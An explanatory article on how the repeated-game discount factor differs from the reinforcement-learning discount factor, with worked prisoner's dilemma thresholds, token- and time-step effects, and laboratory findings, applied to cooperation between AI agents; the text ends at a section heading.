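# The discount factor in reinforcement learning and the discount factor in repeated games: why they are confused and what follows for cooperation between AI agents

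## What are the two discount factors?

A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later payoff counts relative to an earlier one. With a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 10 counts as 9 today if it arrives one period from now, and as 8.1 if it arrives in two. Game theorists use discount factors to study repeated games, in which the same people, firms or states deal with each other again and again. In these games, the discount factor represents how much the players have at stake in the rest of the relationship. Engineers use discount factors in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. They choose the discount factor before training starts, as part of defining what the program should maximise.

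The two discount factors measure different things, although they are written alike and coincide under some conditions. The difference matters when asking whether self-interested AI agents will cooperate, because game theory's usual answer depends on the size of the discount factor.

### One round and many rounds

The usual test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela et al., 2026) describes these values as standard.

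| | Player B cooperates | Player B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **Player A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If player B cooperates, player A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives A more in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do, and B can reason the same way. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Game theorists say that defection dominates cooperation and that mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

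Suppose the same two players now play the game repeatedly. Game theorists call the single game the stage game and each play of it a round. A player who defects in one round may face a partner who defects in the next, and the later loss may outweigh the immediate gain. The shadow of the future is the influence of expected later rounds on present behaviour. It requires no goodwill, since each player still cares only about their own total payoff, and the payoffs in the table are the same as before.

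Repetition alone is not enough to sustain cooperation, however. Suppose both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. Nothing follows the tenth, so it is an ordinary one-round dilemma and both defect. Their choices in the ninth round therefore cannot affect the tenth, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. To avoid this, theorists commonly let the game end at random. Pal and colleagues write w for the probability that the interaction ends after any given round. At w = 1 the game lasts one round, and as w approaches 0 it approaches an infinitely repeated game. For values in between, the players never know during a round whether it is the last.

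### The weight of the next round

The chance that another round with the same partner follows this one is the continuation probability, p, which equals 1 − w. It is one reason to give the next round less than full weight. The other is delay. Even a payoff that is certain to come may be worth less to a player for coming later. Putting the two together gives the game discount, the weight of the next round relative to this one:

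δ = p · exp(−rΔ)

Here Δ is the wall-clock time between rounds, and r is the rate of time preference, or how fast a payoff loses value to the player per unit of clock time. The factor exp(−rΔ) is the fraction of a payoff's value that remains after a wait of Δ. The formula multiplies this fraction by p because the player receives the next payoff only if the next round takes place.

Two firms renew a contract once a year. Each discounts money at a continuous rate of 5 percent a year and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the other will still be in business next year. The one-year delay multiplies the value of the next payoff by exp(−0.05), or about 0.951. Multiplying by 0.9 for the chance of survival gives δ ≈ 0.856, so a payoff of 3 at the next renewal is worth about 2.57 now. Both reductions apply again for the following renewal, which has weight δ². If the survival probability p, the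 discount rate r and the time between rounds Δ stay the same, a payoff k rounds ahead has weight δᵏ.

The discount factor δ in a repeated game combines the probability that the relationship continues, the player's time preference and the time between rounds, Δ. The relationship may end because the partner leaves, goes bankrupt or finds someone else to deal with. A perfectly patient player whose partner has a one in five chance of disappearing after each round has δ = 0.8. So does an impatient player with a wholly reliable partner, if the wait between rounds reduces the value of a payoff by a fifth. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2019) makes the same point about a broader class of games. Its discount rate λ, which corresponds to 1 − δ, can represent either the players' impatience or the probability that the game stops after each stage. The distinction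 doesn't matter for solving the game, but it matters for working out what would raise or lower δ, because the time between rounds and the partner's reliability enter the formula at different places.

### How much weight cooperation needs

Whether a given δ is high enough depends on how a player responds to a defection. The harshest simple response is grim trigger: cooperate until the partner defects, and defect in every round after that. Suppose both players follow it. While neither defects, each earns 3 in every round, and the whole stream is worth

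3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1−δ)

A player who defects instead earns 5 at once. From the next round on the partner defects, the best reply is to defect as well, and the player earns 1 per round. That stream is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1−δ)

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when 3/(1−δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1−δ). Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives 3 ≥ 5(1−δ) + δ, or 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which holds exactly when δ ≥ 1/2. Put another way, defecting gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in each later round, so it brings no net gain once the weights on the later rounds add up to at least 1, the weight on the present round. At δ = 1/2, those weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to exactly 1.

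*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, computes the value of cooperating and of defecting at three discount factors. At 0.4, cooperating is worth 5.0 and defecting about 5.67. At 0.5, both are worth 6.0. At 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. A fairly small change in the discount factor can therefore reverse the decision. The discount factor δ is the product of a continuation probability and a delay factor, so it can fall below the threshold of 0.5 even when both of them are above it. For example, a continuation probability of 0.6 and a delay factor of 0.8 give δ = 0.48, and defecting is then worth more under grim trigger.

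Tit-for-tat needs a higher discount factor than grim trigger to sustain cooperation, because it punishes a single defection for only one round, while grim trigger punishes it forever. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the previous round. Someone who defects once against tit-for-tat and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 now but gets 0 instead of 3 in the next round, after which cooperation resumes. The discounted loss is 3δ, so the deviation fails to pay only if δ ≥ 2/3. Alternating forever between defection and cooperation gives the same threshold. It yields 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1−δ²), which exceeds the 3/(1−δ) from constant cooperation whenever δ is below 2/3. Garrido-Merchán finds that, against tit-for-tat, constant cooperation is worth 7.5 and alternation about 7.81 at a discount factor of 0.6, while at 0.8 cooperation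 is worth 15.0 and alternation about 13.89.

The folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone had published it, generalizes such examples. In this game, a hostile partner can hold a player's average payoff down to 1, but no lower. Suppose each player sees exactly what the other has done (perfect monitoring). Then, for any pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than 1 and that some mixture of the stage game's outcomes can produce, some equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game produces that pair if δ is close enough to 1.

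Three points each is one such pair, so cooperation is among the possible outcomes. But an average of 4.3 for one player and 1.01 for the other also qualifies, as Garrido-Merchán points out. Two players who defect in every round are also in equilibrium however high δ is, since neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. The theorem therefore does not predict that patient players will cooperate. It also assumes that players can remember past rounds. A player whose choice never depends on past rounds cannot punish a defection, so two such players can sustain only mutual defection at any discount factor.

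### The discount factor in training

Reinforcement learning begins with a single decision maker, the program that learns, called the agent. Everything it acts on is its environment. A step is one decision as the training algorithm counts it. In each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward, a number defined by the designers. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions. When a learning agent plays a repeated game, a round may take one step or many, for instance if the agent has to walk across a simulated landscape before it meets its partner.

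Training commonly proceeds in episodes. An episode is a stretch of interaction over which the algorithm adds up rewards before the environment starts afresh. If T is the last step and R(t) is the reward at step t, the total for the episode, called the return, is

R(0) + γR(1) + γ²R(2) + … + γᵀR(T)

or, more briefly, the sum of γᵗR(t) from t = 0 to T. The algorithm adjusts the policy so as to raise the return that the agent gets on average. The factor γ is the training discount, by which a reward shrinks for each further step of delay. Whatever its value, the sum has no term for anything that happens after step T.

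A small example from Garrido-Merchán shows how γ affects expected return in a task with no last step. Three cells lie in a row, and the agent receives a single reward of 1 when it enters the cell on the right. An attempt to move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. With γ = 0.9, the best policy has an expected return of about 0.976 from the middle cell and about 0.857 from the left one. The agent eventually reaches the same reward from either cell, so the returns differ only because the left cell is one move further away. The calculation doesn't include time, so the figures are the same whether a move takes a millisecond or an hour.

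Researchers often translate γ into an effective horizon, the rough number of steps over which rewards still matter. They measure it by adding up the discount weights for all steps, 1 + γ + γ² + …, which gives 1/(1−γ). The horizon is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999. The weights shrink gradually, with no cutoff at the horizon. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has about 37 percent of its full weight, and one 500 steps away has less than 1 percent.

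Designers have computational reasons for keeping γ below 1 that are unrelated to impatience. In one standard method, the algorithm starts with a guess about the value of each situation and repeatedly revises it, replacing it with the immediate reward plus γ times the value of what comes next. Each full pass reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.9, at most about 35 percent of the original error remains after ten passes, and the values eventually converge to a single answer. This guarantee doesn't hold at γ = 1. An engineer may therefore choose 0.9 or 0.99 to ensure convergence, even when the agent's users care as much about reward at step 1,000 as at step 1.

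### Why people confuse them

Write u(k) for a player's payoff in round k, counting from 0, and the two totals look like this:

| | Repeated game | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Total to maximise** | u(0) + δu(1) + δ²u(2) + … | R(0) + γR(1) + γ²R(2) + … + γᵀR(T) |
| **Unit of delay** | one round | one step |
| **Origin of the number** | the chance of another round, the player's time preference and the clock time between rounds | a setting that the designer chooses |
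| **End of the interaction** | random, with its probability already inside δ | step T, outside γ |

In the top row, the discount factor appears in the same place in both sums. In each, it lies between 0 and 1 and is raised to a higher power with each further unit of delay. Game theorists often multiply their total by 1 − δ to turn it into an average per round, but this does not change how strategies rank. The differences between the two factors are in the lower rows and are not visible from the formulas alone.

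The two discount factors can also give exactly the same value. Suppose a learning agent faces a partner who always plays tit-for-tat. The agent then has an ordinary single-agent problem with two situations, depending on whether the partner is about to cooperate or defect. Garrido-Merchán solves this problem by repeated revision with γ = 0.6. The best policy is to alternate between defection and cooperation, and its value when the partner is about to cooperate is 7.8125, the same as the repeated-game calculation gives for δ = 0.6. The values match because each round takes one step and there is no last step, but it is easy to keep treating the two factors as the same in cases where neither condition holds.

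The two discount factors resemble each other partly because of Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953), which introduced games in which the players' choices affect both their payoffs and the situation they face next. Every stage has some probability of being the last, so play ends after a finite number of steps with probability 1, as the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Stochastic game* explains. *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, a set of lecture notes by Kalogiannis (2021), shows that this limits the total payoff. If no payoff is larger than M and the chance of stopping is never smaller than s, a player's expected total is at most M + (1−s)M + (1−s)²M + …, which equals M/s. With payoffs of up to 5 and a stopping chance of at least one in ten, the expected total cannot exceed 50. This series has the form of a discounted sum with discount factor 1−s, although no player in the model is impatient.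 The Markov decision process, the model on which reinforcement learning builds, is a stochastic game with one player, so its discount factor can also be read either as a chance of continuing or as a measure of impatience. In practice, it may be neither of these and simply be a value an engineer chose.

Notation adds to the confusion. Osborne and Rubinstein's standard graduate textbook on game theory (1994) writes the discount factor as δ, while reinforcement learning researchers follow Sutton and Barto's textbook (2018) in writing γ. Garrido-Merchán calls this mismatch "the single most frequent source of confusion" for anyone who reads both literatures. His monograph uses γ for both, states the grim-trigger threshold as γ ≥ 1/2, and concludes that the discount factor in an experiment's configuration file determines whether cooperation is an equilibrium. That is correct for the game he defines,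 which has one round per step and no final step. But using the same letter removes only the difference in symbols. If a round takes twenty steps, or if every episode stops at a fixed T, the number in the configuration file is no longer the weight that a player puts on the next round, and the threshold of 1/2 does not apply to it.

Confusing the two discount factors matters in practice when people reason about AI agents that trade, negotiate or share resources with one another at machine speed. Such agents can play thousands of rounds in the time two people need for one, so the time between rounds, Δ, is very short. In game theory, players who give enough weight to the next round can sustain cooperation. But Δ appears only in δ, not in the return that the agents learned to maximise. It is therefore a mistake to infer that the agents give the future a lot of weight because they interact very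 often, and that they will cooperate as a result.

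## When may one number stand for the other?

The training discount γ can play exactly the part of the game discount δ, as it does in the repeated game that Garrido-Merchán defines, where one step is one round and no step is the last. He also gives a test for claims that two models are the same: translating one into the other must preserve the value of every combination of strategies, and similar-looking formulas are not enough. By that test, γ may stand for δ if every pair of strategies earns the same total in the training objective as in the repeated game, and if the agent then acts on that total. Four conditions guarantee this:

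- Each round takes exactly one of the agent's steps.
- Nothing ends or resets the interaction.
- The agent plays every round with the same partner.
- The agent really does choose so as to maximise the discounted sum in its training objective.

A payoff k rounds ahead is then also k steps ahead and has weight γᵏ, so the thresholds of 1/2 for grim trigger and 2/3 for tit-for-tat apply directly to γ. Garrido-Merchán concludes that, in this case, a researcher who finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 has measured the game's threshold and learned nothing about the learning algorithm.

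A small simulation of the prisoner's dilemma can have the first three properties by design. An agent that negotiates in natural language with changing counterparties has few of these properties, and each missing property changes the weight on the next round by an amount that is usually easy to calculate.

### Rounds that take many steps

If each round takes N steps and its payoff arrives at the end, the next round's payoff arrives N steps later, so its weight relative to the current round's is γᴺ.

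For language models, N can be large because training often treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as one step. With γ = 0.99 and 200 tokens per round, the weight on the next round is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. Although γ is close to 1, this weight is far too low for grim trigger to deter the agent from defecting. At γ = 0.99, the weight stays above 1/2 only if a round takes 68 tokens or fewer, roughly fifty English words. To put a weight of 0.99 on the next round when rounds take 200 tokens, the designer would have to set γ to about 0.99995.

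The agent also partly controls N, because it decides how much to write. If it cuts its replies from 200 tokens to 50, the weight on the next round rises from 0.13 to about 0.61. Repeated-game theory has no counterpart to this, because δ doesn't depend on the length of a player's moves.

Whether a step is a token depends on the training method. *Turn-PPO* (2025) describes the one-token step as the widely used formulation. *SeeUPO* (2026) contrasts it with a formulation in which each step is a complete response. Under the second formulation, a task that consists of a single response has only one step. The task is then a contextual bandit, a problem in which the agent sees a situation, acts once and collects its reward, so there is no later reward for γ to discount.

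Some recent methods use separate discount factors for the two levels. *MARFT* (2025), a method for training several language-model agents together, applies one factor between tokens within an action and another once between successive rewards from the environment. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of the agent's position before each response and before each token. It sets the token-level discount to 1 and the turn-level discount to 0.95, where a turn is one response and the environment's reaction to it.

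The token-level calculation counts a reward in a later turn in full, while the turn-level calculation discounts it by 5 percent per turn. Chen and colleagues combine the two by subtracting the response's average token-level score from each token's score, so that only the turn-level estimate determines how much credit the response receives as a whole. If one response were one round of a game, the turn-level factor of 0.95 would therefore be the closest equivalent to δ. However, none of their four benchmarks is such a game. The agents do household chores described in text, shop on a simulated website, solve a box-pushing puzzle and carry out school-science tasks.

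Other methods have no discount between rounds. GRPO, a popular algorithm, scores each complete run against a group of other runs at the same task and gives every token in a run the same credit, as *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) notes. If the score is the sum of payoffs from several rounds, a payoff in the last round counts as much as one in the first. Chen and colleagues also describe a version of PPO, another standard algorithm, that copies the whole episode's reward to the end of each response and discounts only backwards through that response. A γ of 0.99 in that program would shrink the credit of early tokens in a reply but would not discount later rounds.

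The table shows how much the arrangement matters when each round takes one response of 200 tokens.

| How training counts delay | Discount setting | Weight on the next round |
|---|---|---|
| One factor per token, carried across responses | 0.99 | about 0.13 |
| One factor per complete response | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Separate factors, with the turn-level one setting a response's overall credit | 1 per token, 0.95 per turn | 0.95 |
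| One score for the whole run | none | 1, until the run ends |

A method that discounts per token may not count every token. The basic method in *VAGEN* (2025), which trains models that take both images and text, applies a single γ across tokens but skips those from the environment, as does the token-level calculation of Chen and colleagues. In a negotiation trained this way, a long message from the agent would add to the discounting of later rewards, but one from the other side would not.

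### Environments that can end by chance

Many environments end at random. Suppose each round takes one step and play continues after it with probability p. The training objective multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay, so a payoff k rounds ahead has weight γᵏ if play lasts that long, which happens with probability pᵏ. The effective weight of the next round relative to the current one is therefore γp.

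With γ = 0.6 and p = 0.8, the product is 0.48. The table below shows how a reader who looked at only one of the two numbers would misjudge a partner who plays grim trigger.

| Weight used for the next round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| p alone, 0.8 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| γ alone, 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| γp, 0.48 | 5.77 | 5.92 |

Cooperation looks better if we consider either number alone, but defection is better for the agent that the program trains. In game theory, δ already includes the continuation probability as a factor, whereas reinforcement learning usually keeps that probability separate from γ. For example, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) lists termination probabilities and the discount factor separately in its definition of an environment.

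A researcher who copies a laboratory experiment into a simulation can easily count the chance of another round twice. Suppose the experiment's δ of 0.8 comes entirely from an 80 percent chance of another round. If the simulation continues with probability 0.8 and the researcher also sets γ to 0.8, the agent's weight on the next round is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Grim trigger can still support cooperation, but tit-for-tat cannot, because it needs a weight of at least 2/3. The simulation matches the experiment if it continues with probability 0.8 and γ = 1, or if it never ends and γ = 0.8.

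The error is small at the values engineers commonly use. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.8, the product is 0.79. The error grows if each round takes several steps. With ten steps per round, the weight is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.8, or about 0.72. No single factor can represent an ending at a fixed step, which a later section covers.

### Partners who change

The training discount applies to all the agent's later rewards, from anyone, whereas the game discount in the grim-trigger calculation applies only to payoffs from future rounds with the current partner, because only those payoffs depend on how the agent treats that partner now.

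Suppose an agent has γ = 0.99 and takes one step per round. After each round, there is a 60 percent chance that its partner leaves for good and a stranger who knows nothing of the agent's past takes over. The chance of another round with the same partner is 0.4, so the weight on that round is 0.99 × 0.4, or about 0.40. The agent still expects a long series of payoffs from strangers and values them highly, but it will get those payoffs whether it cooperates or defects now, so they don't affect the choice. With so little weight on future rounds with the same partner, the agent does better by defecting, despite its high γ.

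The case is different when partners come back. Suppose the agent meets one of n neighbours in each round, chosen at random, and each neighbour remembers how the agent treated it. Averaged over the possible waits, the weight on the next meeting with the same neighbour is γ/(γ + n(1−γ)). With five neighbours, this is about 0.95 for γ = 0.99, but only 0.23 for γ = 0.6. A patient agent therefore loses little by rotating among a few partners with good memories. How much changing partners weakens cooperation depends on whether the old partner returns and whether the new one knows what the agent did.

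Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, studied learning agents whose partners change. They placed 32 agents on a network, where each repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma with a random neighbour. Each agent learned from its own rewards and saw only its current opponent's previous action, not who the opponent was. They kept γ at 0.99 and ran 100 networks of each of three types.

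Denser networks produced more defection. In networks where every pair of agents had the same chance of being linked, most runs ended in complete mutual defection when that chance was above 0.2. Defection also increased with the number of links in networks where agents joined one by one and each linked to between one and four existing agents.

The size of γ does not explain this. Son and colleagues calculate that, with their payoffs, constant cooperation against tit-for-tat is worth 20 at γ = 0.99, alternation about 0.15 and constant defection −19.5. The three values become equal only when γ falls to 0.2. They attribute the result to agents with more neighbours playing fewer successive rounds against opponents with the same strategy, which has "similar effects to decreasing the discount factor". An agent that has just exploited someone may next meet a partner who would have defected anyway,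 or one who never retaliates, and in either case the exploitation does not reduce its later rewards.

That explanation is plausible, but Son and colleagues didn't test it by varying γ. It also fails for their third type of network, in which they rewired some of the links but kept the average number of neighbours the same. Defection still tended to rise with more rewiring. Son and colleagues attribute this to shorter paths through the network, which can let defection spread faster, and note that denser networks have shorter paths too. So some of the defection in the dense networks may have come from faster spreading, with no change in what any agent had at stake with its partner.

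For an agent that does maximise its training objective, the three corrections together make the weight on the next round with the same partner γᴺ times the chance that this round takes place. Suppose γ = 0.99, each round takes 20 steps, and the environment continues with probability 0.9 after each round. If it continues, the partner is the same with probability 0.7 and otherwise never returns. The weight is then 0.818 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.52, which is barely enough for grim trigger and too little for tit-for-tat.

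### A discount chosen to make learning work

The calculations so far assume that the agent weights future rewards as its training objective does. But engineers often choose γ for computational reasons.

Andrychowicz and colleagues gave an unusually explicit account of this practice in 2020. They trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robot-control tasks, varying more than fifty settings of the algorithm and the setup around it. Performance depended heavily on the discount factor, γ. A value of 0.99 did reasonably well on all five tasks, and they advise starting there and tuning γ for each environment. In a footnote, they say they assume that the real goal is to maximise undiscounted reward, and that the discount factor is a part of the algorithm that makes learning easier.

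To score the agents, they froze the policy at regular intervals during training, ran it for 100 episodes and averaged the undiscounted sum of rewards. Episodes in these tasks could last 1,000 steps. At γ = 0.99, a reward on the thousandth step has a weight of about 0.00004 in the training objective, measured from the first step, but it has full weight in the score. An engineer who tunes γ against this score is looking for the discounted objective that produces the best undiscounted results.

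The same gap exists in current work on language-model agents. Chen and colleagues train with a turn-level discount of 0.95 but judge the agent mainly by the share of tasks it completes, where a success in the tenth turn counts as much as one in the second.

So γ is weak evidence of what a trained agent values. Designers who set a low γ may not have wanted an impatient agent. An agent trained with a high γ may not have learned to protect its future income, because training can stop at a policy that ignores later rounds even when the objective rewards attention to them. If training finds the best policy for its objective, as in Garrido-Merchán's exact solution of the game against tit-for-tat, γ determines the behaviour. For a large neural network, checking whether training has done so requires examining the agent's behaviour as well as the configuration file.

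### Do people treat the components as interchangeable?

Experimental economists who study repeated games in the laboratory need people to play with a known δ. They can create one by ending the game at random or by shrinking the payoffs from round to round. In theory, the two methods are equivalent for risk-neutral players.

Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, tested whether they are equivalent in practice. They had 192 students at New York University play prisoner's dilemmas with δ = 0.75 throughout, and assigned them to one of four procedures:

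- **Random ending.** After each round, another followed with probability 0.75.
- **Shrinking payoffs, then random ending.** Four rounds took place for certain, with payoffs falling by a quarter each time. After that, payoffs stopped shrinking and each further round followed with probability 0.75.
- **Random ending in blocks.** The game ended at random, but students played four rounds at a time and learned only afterwards whether it had already ended. Rounds after the end didn't count.
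- **Shrinking payoffs, then one final choice.** After four rounds with shrinking payoffs, the students made a single choice between two options. The payoffs matched what grim trigger and constant defection would have earned from then on.

The second procedure avoids the double counting described above, since it never shrinks payoffs and risks an ending at the same time. Each student first played twelve games in which cooperation needed a δ of only 0.29, and then six in which it needed 0.86. At δ = 0.75, mutual cooperation was therefore possible in equilibrium in the earlier games and impossible in the later ones. The rates of cooperation in the first round were:

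| Procedure | Cooperation possible in equilibrium | Cooperation not possible in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Random ending | 75% | 20% |
| Shrinking payoffs, then random ending | 53% | 25% |
| Random ending in blocks | 61% | 18% |
| Shrinking payoffs, then one final choice | 68% | 18% |

Under every procedure, students cooperated much more when cooperation was sustainable in theory. But with the same δ, the cooperation rate was 75 percent when δ came from the risk of the game ending and 53 percent when it came first from shrinking payoffs and then from random ending, a statistically significant difference. Fréchette and Yuksel estimated that students used constant defection more and grim trigger less in the games that began with shrinking payoffs.

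This doesn't contradict the theory, which leaves open which equilibrium people will choose. The games with shrinking payoffs also lasted longer, averaging seven rounds rather than four, so something other than the source of the discount may have affected the students' choices. These longer games produced less cooperation, though, when one might have expected more.

The procedure with one final choice had a high rate of cooperation for a different reason. Experienced students made that choice regardless of what had happened in earlier rounds, so it couldn't serve as a punishment. Cooperation also fell steeply over the four rounds before the final choice, much as it does when people know which round is last. A reader could therefore mistake a cooperation rate of 68 percent for evidence of a shadow of the future when there is little of one.

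When people play each other in experiments, each player also has to guess what the other will do. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed this uncertainty by having people play against a computer and telling them that it followed grim trigger. This turns the game into a decision problem for one person, like that of a learning agent with a fixed partner. A player who defected gained 45 points immediately but lost 45 in every later round, so the threshold for δ was again 1/2. Payoffs did not shrink over time, and the experimenters varied only one component of δ, the chance of another round.

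In the main experiment, 100 university students and 149 online workers each played 24 games, four at each of six values of δ between 0.1 and 0.7. When δ was 0.1, the students cooperated in 9.5 percent of first rounds and the workers in 25.5 percent. When δ was 0.7, the rates were 76 and 74 percent. Another 101 students played with values of δ up to 0.85. They cooperated in 15.4 percent of first rounds at 0.1, 70 percent at 0.67 and 77.7 percent at 0.85.

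People therefore respond strongly to the chance of another round when nothing else varies, but they don't switch at the threshold. At δ = 0.4, where defection earns more on average, over half the participants in the main experiment still cooperated in the first round. Only 2 of the 100 students and 1 of the 149 workers made the best choice in every round of every game. Some cooperated after they had already defected, which could gain them nothing from a partner that never cooperates again after a defection. Others cooperated at first and then defected, apparently because they guessed that the last round had come.

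Ordinary patience should have had no effect, since in theory everyone who faces the same chance of another round should play the same way. Yet among participants with lower scores on a test of cognitive reflection, those who described themselves as more patient cooperated more, clearly among the students but only marginally among the online workers. Duffy and colleagues suggest that people who find the problem hard fall back on habits from outside the laboratory, where waiting for a payoff usually means risking its loss.

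## Does running faster make an agent more patient?

The corrections in the last section convert steps into rounds, and none of them depends on how many seconds either takes. In a repeated game, clock time affects the discount factor through δ = p · exp(−rΔ), where Δ is the time between rounds. If a player's time preference r is a rate per year, shorter rounds raise δ, because less of a year passes before the next payoff. But a fixed γ per step gives the next round the same weight however long a step takes.

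### Players who discount by the clock

Suppose a player's partner is certain to stay, so that p = 1 and δ = exp(−rΔ). In the standard game, grim trigger supports cooperation when δ ≥ 1/2, which is the same as

rΔ ≤ ln 2 ≈ 0.693

This means a payoff may lose at most half its value between one round and the next. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, losing half takes 13.9 years, so two such players could meet once a decade and still sustain cooperation. Tit-for-tat needs δ ≥ 2/3, or rΔ ≤ 0.405, which allows about eight years between rounds.

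At the same 5 percent discount rate, one round a year gives δ ≈ 0.951 and one round a day gives δ ≈ 0.99986. With one round a second, δ differs from 1 by less than two parts in a billion. Faster play makes this player more patient from round to round, but δ is already far above the threshold with one round a year. Speed determines whether δ clears the threshold only for a very impatient player. If a payoff loses half its value every hour, the next round has a weight of about 0.00000006 when rounds are a day apart and about 0.99 when they are a minute apart.

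The risk that the relationship will end usually matters more than impatience, and whether faster interaction lowers that risk per round depends on its cause. The two firms in the first section, with a yearly contract and a 10 percent risk of bankruptcy each year, had δ ≈ 0.856. If they switch to monthly contracts, each contract period carries only a small part of the yearly bankruptcy risk, and δ rises to about 0.987. But if the 10 percent risk came from the renewal itself, because one negotiation in ten ends in a quarrel, monthly contracts would repeat that risk every month. δ would then rise only to about 0.896, and it couldn't exceed 0.9 however short the contracts became.

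A monthly contract is probably also worth less than a yearly one. If all four payoffs shrink in the same proportion, cooperating and defecting keep their relative value, so the thresholds don't change. The thresholds would rise if a single defection could still earn a whole year's profit.

### Agents trained with a discount per step

An agent with γ = 0.95 whose rounds each last one step has an effective horizon of 20 rounds. That is 20 days at one round a day, 20 seconds at one a second and 20 milliseconds at one a millisecond. The weight on the next round is 0.95 in all three cases, so speeding up the whole interaction doesn't change the incentive to cooperate.

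Moving a trained agent to a faster computer doesn't change its patience. Training used γ to shape the policy, but the trained policy only maps observations to actions. The same observations produce the same actions at any speed, unless the agent observes the time.

Running faster can even lower the weight an agent puts on the next round, if the agent makes more decisions per round and the rounds stay the same length. This problem is familiar from robotics, where the environment changes continuously and an engineer chooses how often the agent acts. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, worked out how γ must be adjusted when that frequency changes.

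Let g be the discount per second, so that a reward t seconds ahead has weight gᵗ. An agent that acts every Δ seconds reaches its k-th later reward after kΔ seconds, and that reward should have weight g raised to the power kΔ. A program that discounts once per step produces exactly this weight if it uses

γ = g^Δ

Tallec and colleagues also multiply each reward by Δ, so that the total doesn't grow merely because the agent collects rewards more often.

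The effective horizon is 1/(1−γ) steps of Δ seconds each, or Δ/(1−γ) seconds. If γ stays fixed while Δ shrinks, the horizon goes to zero. Suppose the engineer instead rescales γ to g^Δ, where g is the discount factor per second. For small Δ, 1 − g^Δ is approximately −Δ ln g, so Δ cancels and the horizon approaches −1/ln g seconds. Since g^Δ equals exp(−rΔ) with r = −ln g, rescaling gives the training objective a time preference of r per second.

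Suppose an agent acts 10 times a second with γ = 0.99. Its horizon is 100 steps, or 10 seconds. If it acts 50 times a second with the same γ, the horizon falls to 2 seconds. Raising γ to 0.99^(1/5), or about 0.998, restores the 10 seconds.

The same change can remove the incentive to cooperate. Suppose two robots play one round of the standard game every second, with the payoff at the end of each round, and we vary only how often each robot acts.

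| Actions per second | Weight on the next round, γ fixed at 0.99 | Weight on the next round, γ rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |

If γ is fixed, the robots that act 100 times a second fall below the grim-trigger threshold, even though they meet the same partner as often as the slower robots do and for the same payoffs.

When a language model has a γ per token, producing the same tokens in half the time leaves the weight on the next round unchanged, but finishing sooner by writing fewer tokens raises it.

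Rescaling γ corrects the objective but doesn't guarantee that the agent can learn from it. Q-learning methods estimate the long-run value of each available action and pick the highest, which works poorly when steps are very short. An action that lasts a few milliseconds barely affects the total reward, so the differences between actions are hard to distinguish from estimation error. Tallec and colleagues prove that these differences vanish as Δ goes to zero. In their experiments, two standard Q-learning methods performed badly with small steps even though γ had been rescaled. Their own algorithm, which estimates the differences between actions separately, performed much better.

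The proof applies to environments that change smoothly. A repeated game doesn't, but a high γ creates a similar difficulty against tit-for-tat. At γ = 0.999, constant cooperation is worth 3,000. A single defection followed by a return to cooperation gains 2 and loses about 3, a net loss of about 1. The agent therefore has to detect a difference of one part in 3,000, or one part in 300,000 at γ = 0.99999. The difference is easy to detect against grim trigger, where a defection loses about two thirds of the total.

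Steps may also vary in length. An agent that negotiates by message may wait a millisecond for one reply and a day for the next, and a fixed γ per step discounts both waits equally. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, state the discount per second and raise it to the power of the number of seconds that pass. These per-second discounts can look low to an engineer used to 0.99, but 0.5 per second is about 0.98 per step for a robot that takes a reading every 30 milliseconds.

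De Asis and Sutton also discount the first reward for the time it took to arrive, whereas the usual formula counts it in full. If all steps are equally long, this multiplies every total by the same factor and changes no decision, but it matters when step lengths vary. They tested the change on a simulated motor whose steps averaged between 40 and 120 milliseconds, with a 1 percent chance of a delay of about a second. After tuning, the version with the extra discount never did worse than the usual one and sometimes did significantly better.

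### How video-game agents hide the clock

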